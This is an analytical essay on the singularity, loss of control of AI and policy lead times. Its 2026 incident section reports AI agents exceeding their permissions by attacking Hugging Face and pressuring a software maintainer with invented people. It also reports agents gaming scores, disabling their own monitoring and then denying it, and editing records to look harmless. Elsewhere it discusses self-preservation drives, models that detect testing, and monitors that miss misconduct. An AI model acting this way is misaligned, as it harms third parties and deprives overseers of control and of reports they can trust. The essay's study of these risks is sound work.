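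Some of an AI's behaviour may be predictable even if nobody knows its goal. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that systems that improve themselves will come to resemble the rational agents of economic theory and will show four "drives": efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. A machine that proves theorems and a machine that makes paperclips would both do better with more computing power, and both would fail if someone destroyed them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's similar list includes better reasoning and better technology, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*. Arbital compares this to an engineer who recognises superconducting cables in an alien machine and can tell that it moves electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity is for.

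These are tendencies, and *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) discusses exceptions, such as systems that would have reason to change their own goals. The argument applies best to a system that pursues a goal over a long period, and much less to one that does a limited job and stops.

Even if all these predictions are right, we would still know very little about what life would be like. Someone in 1700 might have correctly predicted that people in 2000 would still obey gravity, take nine months to have a baby and want more energy, but those predictions give no idea of an ordinary day at the office. Vinge thought there was a more basic problem, which is that if minds could copy and merge parts of themselves, it might not even be clear who counts as a person. He also doubted that the new era would fit "the classical frame of good and evil".

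If we can't picture daily life after a singularity, that is a serious problem for a novelist but less so for a planner, who mostly needs to know whether people will be alive, healthy and able to influence what happens to them. Those questions may be hard, but answering them doesn't require a picture of daily life.

The roboticist Hans Moravec told Vinge in 1982 that the change would look smooth to anyone who took part in it. "I intend to ride that curve," he said. Vinge granted that his own claim might not matter much if people became smarter along the way. But that would only help future forecasters, and people have to make decisions now.

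### Farming, printing and industry

People couldn't foresee the results of earlier revolutions either. The first farmers had no idea that their descendants would live in cities and pay taxes. Gutenberg's contemporaries didn't foresee the effects of printing, although Mo Gawdat says people controlled the press well. Ordinary human research also led to the air conditioner, which people in the 11th century couldn't have recognised even though they had the same brains as people today.

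A singularity would speed up change, leaving less time to respond to it. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, and Britain passed its first factory law with paid inspectors in 1833. Parliament therefore had 62 years to see what factories did to people before it acted with much effect. At ten times the pace, the same amount of change would take about six years. Similarly, if people can usefully foresee ten years of change at today's pace, they could foresee only about one year at ten times that pace.

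The singularity would also add a new kind of actor. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2007 that human brains had produced all social and technological progress until then. Anyone predicting the effects of printing in 1450 at least knew what printers, priests and princes tend to want. Vinge thought the closest precedent was the arrival of humans among the other animals. Stone Age hunters could learn new ways to hunt much faster than their prey could evolve defences.

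For Vinge's argument, the new kind of actor matters more than speed. Faster change shortens the period that people can foresee, but most forecasts rely on knowledge of human nature, which is less useful for predicting an actor with unfamiliar aims. Today's language models resemble people more than this suggests, because they learned from human writing. Nobody knows how much of that resemblance would remain after many generations of AI designed by other AI.

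### The event horizon

Klainerman notes that Elon Musk said in February 2025 that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity". Four months later, Sam Altman said we were past it. In physics, an event horizon is only a point of no return, but people who use the image often mean that nobody can see what lies ahead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), nothing unusual happens at the horizon to someone falling in. Her watch runs normally, and she could not detect the crossing with any measurement made on the spot.

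General relativity describes what happens on both sides of a black hole's horizon and breaks down only at the singularity itself. Many physicists take this as a sign that the theory is incomplete, not that the world is impossible to understand there. Vinge explained in 1998 that he had something similar in mind, a place where a simple model fails and "some more complicated description is necessary", which is a reason to look for a better model.

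Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, prefers the image of a black hole's event horizon to that of the singularity inside it. He argues that people can reason about life after the historical singularity, just as they can infer what the inside of a black hole is like without seeing it. That is a fair use of the physics, but a black hole hides its inside from people who stay outside, and no one would observe a historical singularity from outside. People who lived through one would keep learning about it as it happened, although they might not learn fast enough.

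The image also makes claims like Altman's impossible to check. The position of a real event horizon depends on the whole future, including what falls into the black hole later, so nobody can establish today that they have crossed one. Altman added that the world was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be", but it would feel that way whether or not we had crossed a horizon.

### Planning for something unpredictable

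If nobody could know anything about the world after a singularity, nobody would have a reason to prefer one plan for it to another, or to no plan. Vinge can't have thought the future would be that unknowable, because he subtitled his 1993 essay "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era". He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and wrote that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", though he admitted that the right nudge might not be obvious. In 2008, he added that people can't trace the causes that determine what becomes dangerous and when, and that this might paralyse some of them and turn others into "fanatical suppressionists".

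Planners can work on many problems that would arise before the future became unknowable. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists challenges that an intelligence explosion could bring, including new bioweapons, swarms of drones, a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, and disputes over the rights of digital beings. According to the paper, many of these would probably go badly unless people prepare. A country can improve its defences against bioweapons without knowing what a superintelligence would eventually do.

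People can also watch for signs of which future they are in. For planning purposes, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, distinguished three cases: no singularity, a sudden one and a gradual one. That same year he proposed a way to tell whether the first was likely. If programmers kept writing large systems line by line, he expected the systems to become too complex for them to manage and progress to level off. A singularity was more likely if the most powerful systems came to look more like animals than engineering, with behaviour that nobody had fully specified. He thought such systems might appear in ten or fifteen years. This was a very good forecast, since neural networks that learn from data began to dominate AI in about 2012, but it shows only that one obstacle to a singularity has gone.

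People can also influence the conditions in which a singularity begins. In one of Vinge's scenarios, two countries race to build superintelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed will win permanently. They spy on each other with better and better technology until, in the final hours of the race, both take enormous risks. Vinge thought this might cause human extinction, and he hoped for a gradual transition because it would be much safer. Tired officials in the last hours of an arms race would struggle to build a superintelligence carefully, and people can foresee that without predicting what it would think.

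People may also be able to influence whether a singularity begins at all. Vinge thought they could not, because a country that banned such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first. He may have been right, but that is a prediction about human governments, so the limits on predicting superintelligence don't help settle it. If a singularity is irreversible, not knowing what would follow is a reason to wait, because a society that waits can still go ahead later. Waiting also has drawbacks, such as deaths from diseases that AI might have cured sooner, so this argument alone doesn't determine how long to wait.

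## Whether people would lose control

Vernor Vinge claimed that the future would become unknowable because he assumed that superhuman minds would decide most of what happens. That would be true only if people lost control of AI or gave it up, and either could happen without a singularity.

### Two routes

By the usual definition, people have lost control of AI when one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be impossible or extremely costly. The second condition excludes many incidents. Most people would say OpenAI's agents were out of control when they spent six days attacking Hugging Face in July 2026, but the attack doesn't meet the definition because OpenAI could still stop them, and did. Officials and journalists often use the phrase more loosely, so a warning about "loss of control" can refer to anything from a brief incident at one company to the end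 of human government.

People could lose control of AI because AI systems actively work against attempts to correct them, for example by hiding what they do or copying themselves to computers their developers can't reach. People could also lose control passively, without any resistance from AI, by handing over one decision after another because AI decides better or more cheaply, until they can no longer manage without it.

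Experts disagree widely about how likely the active route is. Some think AI will never have the abilities it would need, or that monitoring would catch it in time. Others take human extinction seriously as a possible outcome. They disagree mostly about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and where people will use it.

### From intelligence to power

The argument for the active route has three premises:

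1. A system much more intelligent than people would have more power than they do.
2. Its goals might differ from theirs.
3. People could not correct it in time.

In this argument, intelligence is skill at finding actions that achieve a goal, and power is the ability to get what one wants. People often have much more of one than the other. A brilliant prisoner has little power, a dull heir can have a great deal, and the cleverest people rarely govern. But the differences in intelligence between people are small compared with the gap between people and the AI systems this argument concerns. An AI system with internet access also starts in a better position than the prisoner, because it can earn money, write software, persuade people and run as many copies of itself as it has chips for.

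The premise about goals has the most evidence behind it. Training rewards behaviour, and more than one goal can produce the same behaviour. Researchers once trained an agent to collect a coin that sat in the same place in every level of a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Its behaviour during training was consistent with either goal. Most such errors are harmless, and they are dangerous only if the system's goals give it a reason to resist correction. Many goals might do so, according to Omohundro's argument about AI "drives", because a system with almost any long-term goal will do better if nobody switches it off.

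The premise about correction matters most. People don't have to get an AI's goals right the first time if they can fix mistakes later. To do that, someone has to notice the mistake, convince whoever is in charge, and act before the system has made itself hard to stop. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals would have a reason to behave well until then. Today's models can often tell when someone is testing them, which is one of the abilities a system would need to do this.

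### Apes and people

People who make this argument often compare humanity's position to that of the great apes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Gorillas are much stronger than people, and hardly anyone wishes them harm, yet their survival depends on what people decide about forests, roads and hunting.

The comparison with gorillas supports the link between intelligence and power, but less than it seems to. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for nearly all of that time people were no great threat to gorillas, even though human brains were already much like today's. People became powerful later, as they accumulated crops, writing, guns and larger populations. An AI wouldn't need to wait that long, because it could use the knowledge and machines that people already have. But people would have them too, along with other AI systems, whereas gorillas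 had none of the tools that made people powerful.

A bigger difference is that apes did not design people, so an argument from apes leaves out most of what gives people a chance of keeping control. Apes didn't choose what early humans would want, test a few of them before the rest spread, or control their food supply. AI developers do something like all three, since they choose the training, test the models and control the chips.

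Designing something helps only as far as the designers understand it, though. Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos 5 before release did not reveal how recklessly it could behave. Designers also want to use what they build, so they connect it to their bank accounts and power grids themselves. Gorillas never gave humans control of the forest in this way. The comparison shows that a species can lose control of its future without anyone intending it, but we can infer very little from it about how likely that is when the weaker party builds the stronger one.

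### The case for ordinary safeguards

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the inference from intelligence to power. They point out that people today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can do far more because of better technology. AI is part of that technology, so a fair comparison would be between AI and people who use AI. They prefer to ask how much power an AI system has, because people can withhold power from a system however intelligent it is.

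Most of the safeguards they recommend are familiar from other industries. A company can give each system access only to what its job requires, keep records and audit them, and install automatic cut-outs. None of this requires anyone to trust the system or to approve every step it takes. Stock markets provide an example. On May 6, 2010, automated trading helped to send US share prices down about 9 percent, mostly within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped to stop the fall, and prices soon recovered most of the loss. No person could have reacted that quickly, and none had to. (The trading programs weren't trying to get around the pause, however, which a hostile AI would.)

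Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on slow adoption. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes between the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, and the spread of those products through society. A language model is an invention, and a code editor that runs on it is a product. Some people already use such products to make simple apps, while software tailored to each person would come later, as people adapt. These delays give people time to find problems. A hospital, for example, would want to see an AI system do well at paperwork before letting it prescribe drugs.

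This account fits hospitals well, but it fits AI companies less well because they can put a new model to work on their own research almost at once. The model that drove the attack on Hugging Face was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release, so slow public adoption gave no protection. A period of good behaviour is also weaker evidence if the system can tell that it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. They may be right, but engineers haven't solved it yet.

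*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies or easy to control. It says their policy conclusions may be right anyway, partly because of competition, since a country that slows its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks will be worse off.

Competition can also push companies to weaken their own safeguards. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. An hour of the agent's work takes 100 minutes to check, so a company with 1,000 agents would need about 1,700 people checking at all times. A rival with as many agents that checks one action in twenty would need about 83. If nothing goes wrong for a year, the first company will find it hard to justify the expense to its investors. Faster agents would widen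 the difference in staffing.

Competition doesn't always have this effect. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because a crash is visible and expensive for the airline, and regulators can ground its planes. AI companies face weaker versions of those pressures. Outsiders often learn about a failure only when the company tells them, and someone else may suffer the damage, as Hugging Face did.

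### What happened in 2026

Several organisations investigated AI agents that had exceeded their instructions in 2026. The agents that attacked outside systems did so during cybersecurity tests, in which people had told them to attack something and switched off some of the usual safeguards. At OpenAI, agents had already begun to exchange messages and reach the internet without permission during training runs in May. The dates in the table are directly relevant to whether people can correct AI in time.

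| Organisation running the test | Behaviour began | Organisation noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (earliest of four incidents) | January | August |
| OpenAI | May, and about July 10 against Hugging Face | Partly in late May, fully on July 19–20 |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 25 | July 28 |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the behaviour to agents cheating to get better scores, persisting with tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from one another. Ninety-three percent of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves came from a set that no OpenAI model had ever solved. In many cases they already had the answer they needed but carried on because they had misunderstood how OpenAI would mark it.

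According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Earlier accounts of the incident, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", had suggested one or two. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. An OpenAI team had seen some unauthorised messages in late May, but the leaders who handled the first security response in early July didn't know how significant these were. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off.

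Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that description and now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that their targets were real. When researchers replayed the worst incident with stronger hints that it was real, the model kept attacking, and it stopped only when they made this unmistakable. Anthropic considers the incidents serious but not a new kind of misalignment. It found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight.

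The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Nearly all of them came from Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into public software and invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no real-world harm, but judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. The volunteer refused the code, which is a small counterexample to Mo Gawdat's claim that the smarter party always gets through, at least while the gap in intelligence is as small as it is now.

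People could always shut the agents down, so none of these cases was a loss of control, even where people noticed only after the agents had finished. But the cases show that agents can do harmful things that their developers didn't intend and nobody asked for, and that the developers may take days or months to notice. Such delays aren't limited to these tests. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two further incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

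The implications of these cases for much stronger systems are harder to judge. The agents were mostly trying to finish tasks people had set, which is very different from trying to take over. But some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. Omohundro's argument predicts this sort of behaviour, and before 2026 there was little sign of it outside experiments designed to provoke it.

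More capable models don't reliably behave worse. In Anthropic's simulation of its worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. But AISI (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Anthropic is cautious about the lower rate in its newer models because they took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. Nobody can be sure how they would behave if they thought the situation was real.

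The evidence also covers only the agents that people caught. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious as its four, which suggests such behaviour is currently rare. But one of the monitors it tested would have missed the worst incident, because the model's stated reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it. A stronger system would presumably be better at both. Detection can improve too, since Anthropic's newest monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. It is unclear whether detection will keep improving as fast as the models do.

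### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society passively, through small improvements in AI, without any sudden leap or hostile system. On this account, economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they have needed people to run. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This gives ordinary people some leverage even where they aren't consulted, and they would lose it if AI did the work.

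Suppose a bank's AI system makes better loans than its managers do. Overruling it usually loses money, so the bank stops letting managers do so. Twenty years later, nobody at the bank has ever judged a loan. The directors still have the legal right to switch the system off, but they would have to stop lending while the staff learned how. If the other banks have done the same, the whole country is in that position. Taking control back has become extremely costly, as the definition requires, even though nobody resisted correction.

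Governments could drift in a similar way. A government funded by income tax has a selfish reason to keep its people healthy, educated and employed, and that reason would fade if most of its revenue came from a few AI companies. Many political scientists think oil has had this effect in some countries. Norway, the usual counterexample, already had a strong democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still has one. So needing people's labour isn't the only thing that makes a government serve them, and it may matter a great deal whether good institutions exist before the money arrives.

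*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a harsher version, in which AI displaces workers until many of them can't afford to live. Because no single system or event causes the damage, fixing one model wouldn't prevent it. Prevention would mostly require managing how AI spreads through society and making sure people's needs are met.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies a weak point in such scenarios, which is their assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption. If AI stalled when it could do nine-tenths of all work, the people who did the last tenth would have enormous leverage, because they could stop everything by going on strike. People also keep their votes when they lose their jobs, and they have taken back power from dominant institutions before. The United States broke up Standard Oil in 1911, after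 the company had dominated American oil refining for about thirty years. But the country could still refine oil afterwards because the people who knew how to do it kept working. It would be harder for a society to choose to take back control of its banks from AI if people had forgotten how to run them.

Kulveit and colleagues explain convincingly how people could lose leverage, but their case that people could never get it back is weaker. Their argument is strongest if AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly everything, including supervising AI.

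### How speed changes the risk

Neither route requires a curve that reaches infinity, or even an intelligence explosion. Superintelligence could arrive slowly and still resist correction, and the passive route needs only AI that does most work more cheaply than people. People could also keep control during an explosion if safeguards improve as quickly as the systems they guard.

An explosion would make the active route much more dangerous, though, because it would leave less time to correct mistakes. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January incident. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, as recent measurements suggest, it more than tripled during that delay. At three times the pace, it would have grown almost fortyfold, and Anthropic would have been investigating an old model while a far more capable one was in use. AISI concluded that it had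 fallen behind even at the present pace. Its staff had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved.

Faster progress also increases the pressure to cut corners, because it makes a lead of a few months worth more. It widens the gap between the strongest system and those that could help supervise it.

The effect of speed on the passive route is less clear. Slower change gives voters and lawmakers more time to respond, and institutions more time to adapt, before people lose their leverage. But people are more likely to accept a change that comes in small steps, and a sudden loss of jobs might alarm them enough to act. Slowing AI down would therefore do much more to prevent a system from escaping correction than to prevent people from handing over their decisions.

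## When an uncertain event is near enough to plan for

Safeguards against losing control of AI help only if they work by the time people need them, and some take years to set up. The time from the decision to start a preparation until it works is its lead time. An event is near, for a particular preparation, if starting later might mean the preparation isn't ready before the event. The number of years that counts as near therefore depends on the preparation's lead time.

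If a preparation takes three years and a government could begin it now or five years from now, the choice matters only if the event comes between three and eight years from now. If it comes sooner, even starting now is too late, and if it comes later, the government can wait five years. Halstead's August forecast for an automated coder was 60 percent by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. On those figures, the preparation would have about a 40 percent chance of being ready in time if begun now, and a five-year delay would cut that to about 20 percent.

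### How long preparations take

The dates below show roughly how long some real preparations took.

| Preparation | Began | Working | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk AI | April 2021 | December 2027 (planned) | 6 years 8 months |
| START I, a nuclear arms treaty | June 1982 | December 1994 | 12 years 6 months |
| New START, a later version | Spring 2009 | February 2011 | Under 2 years |
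| International Atomic Energy Agency | December 1953 | July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
| Britain's AI testing institute | April 2023 | May 2024 | 13 months |
| A doctorate in the United States | – | – | 5 to 6 years |

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a law can take. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the first bans took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that marks exams or sorts job applications, were due in August 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has delayed most of them by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. ChatGPT came out while lawmakers were still negotiating, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the proposal had barely covered. Amending an existing law can be much faster. A ban on apps that make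 fake nude images passed the European Parliament in June 2026 and takes effect this month.

Treaties vary even more in how long they take. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes START as perhaps the closest parallel to an agreement limiting AI. The United States and the Soviet Union opened talks in 1982 and signed the treaty in July 1991. The Soviet Union dissolved months later, and the treaty took effect in 1994 between the United States, Russia and three other former Soviet republics. Its successor, START II, never took effect, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), but New START took less than two years, partly because the United States and Russia already knew how to inspect each other's weapons.

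*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives longer intervals. Armies first used chemical weapons on a large scale in 1915, and the comprehensive ban dates from 1993. The first nuclear attack came in 1945 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. These intervals aren't really lead times, because governments made little effort for many of those years. But the weapons had already been used, so negotiators could learn from what had happened. The paper conjectures that the world will have less time between credible evidence that an AI system is dangerous and the system's deployment, though it acknowledges that this compares a guess with measured intervals.

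Britain took about a year to go from announcing a taskforce to publishing the first test results from its testing institute. It could move that quickly because it hired people who had already trained elsewhere. If every country tried this at once, they would run out of specialists, and new ones take years to train.

People can agree on an event's date and still disagree about whether it is near. If they expect superintelligence in 2032, it is near for anyone who wants a treaty like START I, but still far enough away that delaying a national testing body by a year might do little harm.

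An event can also be too near for some preparations. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if the earliest forecasts are right, many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready in time. They recommend starting immediately and favouring work that can be finished quickly. Early groundwork can also shorten later preparation, as it did for New START. For this reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists measures that countries could begin today, before they agree on a treaty.

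### What a plan is worth

Lead time determines when a preparation has to begin, but not whether it is worth the money. A simple rule for that is to prepare if

chance of the event × loss × share of the loss averted > cost.

The relevant chance is that of the event happening while the plan is in effect. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the event would cause a loss of $1,000 and the plan would prevent a tenth of it. The plan then saves $100 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the plan costs $1, it is worth carrying out when the chance is above 1 percent, but if it costs $50, the chance must be above 50 percent.

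Now suppose three people consider both plans, each of which would work for the next ten years. The last two columns give the expected saving minus the cost.

| Median date for the event | Chance within ten years | Plan costing 1 | Plan costing 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 80% | +79 | +30 |
| 2040 | 40% | +39 | −10 |
| 2070 | 8% | +7 | −42 |

Their median dates are as much as forty years apart, yet all three should support the cheap plan, while only the first should support the expensive one. There is therefore no need to argue about dates if a plan is cheap enough, but the decision on the expensive plan depends on whether 2030 or 2040 is the better estimate.

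The share of the loss that a plan would avert deserves as much debate as the date of the event, but it usually gets less. Even someone certain that superintelligence will arrive in 2028 has no reason to pay for a plan that won't work. If the plans avert only 1 percent of the loss, the cheap one is worthwhile only if the event has at least a 10 percent chance of happening, and the expensive one costs more than it could ever save.

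Some plans are useful even if the event never happens. Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with these, and their examples include technical expertise in government and the capacity to test AI systems. A testing body that finds security flaws in today's models might be worth its cost even without a singularity, and then nobody would need a forecast to justify it. Other plans make sense only if the event comes at a certain time. For example, the case for tough safety requirements in the next year or two depends on dangerous AI being close, while a wait-and-see policy on retraining workers is reasonable only if there is still time to wait.

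### Waiting for clear signs

A planner might prefer to wait until an intelligence explosion has visibly begun. Li and colleagues calculated how much warning their ideal observer would get. In their model, improvements to AI software arrive at random times, but increasingly often. The table gives the average time the observer needs to detect that progress is accelerating, and the time left after that before the formula reaches infinity.

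| Size of each improvement | Time until detection | Average time left | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.4 to 10.8 months |
| 10 percent | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4 to 6.9 months |
| Doubling | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.9 to 2.8 months |
| Tenfold | 24.9 months | 8 days | 2 to 19 days |

Small improvements give more warning because the observer sees many of them and can watch the gaps between them shrink. If each improvement doubles the quality of the software, the observer has to wait for nine before deciding. By then the software is 512 times as good as at the start and progress is about eleven times as fast, so most people would say the explosion had already happened. If each improvement is only 1 percent, the software is less than four times as good when the observer decides.

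Even ten months is shorter than every lead time in the first table. It might be long enough to activate a law a parliament had already passed, but not to write a new one.

Li and colleagues stress that these are illustrations, not forecasts. Nobody knows how large a typical improvement is, and the model leaves out limits on computing power and data. The observer also has unrealistic advantages, such as knowing the starting rate of improvements and the strength of the acceleration. They suspect, but haven't proved, that an observer who didn't know the starting rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. With improvements of 1 percent, that would reduce the ten months to about seven and a half. If the observer also didn't know the strength of the acceleration, no test of a fixed length could reliably detect every case, because a very weak acceleration looks just like steady progress.

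But real observers have evidence that the model leaves out. They can interview researchers, as METR did at Anthropic, and they can watch AI take over part of the work, whereas the model's timeline starts only when AI does all of it. Real warning could therefore be longer than the table suggests, but anyone relying on that would be betting that companies will let outsiders look.

As the explosion gets closer, the uncertainty about its date stays just as large relative to the time left. If each improvement is a doubling, the average time left in the model is always 4.2 times the current doubling time, with a 90 percent range of about 2.1 to 7.1 times. When software takes 4.5 months to double, the average is 19 months and the range is 10 to 32. When it takes one month, the average is about four months and the range is two to seven. Even an observer who knows every number in the model faces this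 uncertainty.

A forecast date moves whenever an improvement comes early or late, so Li and colleagues suggest tying plans to the current pace of progress instead of the calendar. In their example, a response that takes twelve months has to begin while software still takes at least 5.6 months to double if it is to have a 95 percent chance of being ready in time.

The calculations use an estimate that software already doubles every 4.5 months. On these numbers, a twelve-month response would miss the 95 percent standard even if it began on the day AI took over all the research, because the longest response that would meet the standard takes just under ten months. A law as slow as the EU's high-risk rules would have to begin while software took about three years to double, far slower than its recent pace. Any response with a long lead time therefore has to start before AI does all the research,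 when the evidence for an explosion is still weak.

A plan tied to the pace of progress also needs someone to measure that pace and a response for when it changes. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as AI having automated half of the work of machine-learning researchers. They worry that otherwise each advance may look too modest for people to agree that anything serious is happening. Sarma and colleagues are more cautious about triggers. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that their designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. They would use such indicators to structure regular reviews, without committing anyone to a particular response. A trigger seems worth having, but mainly if the response is ready and someone has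 a duty to carry it out.

### Early on weak evidence or late on strong evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which drew on more than 100 independent experts, says that governments can entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) used the same dilemma as a starting point for state policy.

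The need to prepare before a danger is clear is hardest to avoid for loss of control. The 2025 report says reducing this risk would take a lot of advance work on technical safety and on the ability to test and govern AI. If AI progresses extremely fast and systems commonly hide their aims, waiting until the danger is clear might not leave enough time. The report also says policymakers should consider the cost of preparing and the possibility that the risk never materialises, which is roughly what the cost rule does.

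One way to reduce the dilemma is to sort risks by when their warning signs should appear. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, accepts that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to backfire, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm could be severe. It defers only risks for which better evidence about the relevant capabilities should arrive before the harm. Safeguards are much easier to design once people know how a capability will arise. This approach assumes that safety research will speed up along with AI, so that people still foresee the deferred risks in time. That is a big assumption, given that OpenAI's agents had been exchanging unauthorised messages for weeks before its leaders understood what the messages meant.

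Another way is to make early rules produce evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that the main aim for now is to make risks easier to find, study and discuss, rather than to get every substantive rule right. For example, a duty to report serious incidents is useful even if regulators are wrong about which incidents matter most. The paper also warns that demands for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, as when a tobacco company used them to try to delay action on smoking.

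The ozone layer is an encouraging precedent. Chemists predicted in 1974 that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage it. In March 1985, governments agreed on a convention that committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on the gases. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica, and by September 1987 countries had signed the Montreal Protocol, which did set limits. They already had a forum, a research programme and people who knew the subject, so they could act quickly when the evidence became strong. It also helped that substitutes for the gases existed and that the problem grew over decades, and governments may have neither advantage with AI.

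### What later AI can't do for us

One argument for preparing much less is that people should work on making superintelligence friendly and leave everything else until later, because a hostile superintelligence would make other preparations useless and a friendly one could solve the remaining problems better than people could.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with part of this. If AI is about to transform the search for new drugs, for example, paying more people to search by hand has limited value. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later, because nanotechnology will probably arrive well after AI can help with that work. But they give several reasons why some problems can't wait.

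A problem may arise before the AI that could solve it. For instance, someone might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country. A later superintelligence could be clever enough to restore the balance of power, but it would probably belong to the people who had seized control.

Some work depends on people and institutions that AI can't speed up much. Leaders serve terms of several years, treaties take time to negotiate, and officials need time to learn a subject. In 2020, a US advisory committee met to consider Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly in part because the law required 15 days' notice of the meeting. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later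 wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

Some agreements are possible only before anyone knows who will win, because the winner would no longer have a reason to sign. Suppose the United States and China each think they might be first to build superintelligence. Both might prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's resources to a 20 percent chance of having everything, so they could agree in advance to share.

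That last argument is weaker than the others, because the winner would have little reason to keep an earlier promise either, and a superintelligence might make one impossible to enforce. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such promises are very hard to make credible, though they hope AI could help. A country confident of winning would also see less to gain from the deal.

Their argument about human institutions is stronger, and it doesn't depend on how friendly the AI is. They don't give figures for how long institutional delays last, but most of the lead times in the first table are longer than the 17 months in the simple model of an explosion. They also point out that people can prepare to use AI's help. In early 2025, civil servants doing sensitive work in the United States and Britain couldn't easily use the best public models. Changing procurement rules and training staff would be cheap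 compared with most plans, and it would be better to start before an intelligence explosion than during one.

### Objections to planning early

One worry about the cost rule is that it could justify any precaution, because a large enough loss can make up for any small probability. If the loss is a billion instead of 1,000, the rule justifies the plan that costs 50 even when the chance of the event is one in a million. Sarma and colleagues also worry that people can defend almost any amount of spending on precautions by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

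This is a good reason not to use the rule alone when the possible loss is human extinction. The rule also has a term for whether the plan works, and that term becomes very hard to estimate when the stakes are enormous. A slowdown in one country might make everyone safer, or it might give the lead to a less careful rival. With a billion at stake, a slight change in the odds between those outcomes could make the same plan look essential or disastrous. It is more sensible to compare plans by how much loss each averts per unit of cost and fund the best ones from a limited budget. In any case, the chances discussed here aren't tiny. In November, a group of forecasters put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. Even someone who thinks they were wildly overconfident could still put the chance far above one in a million.

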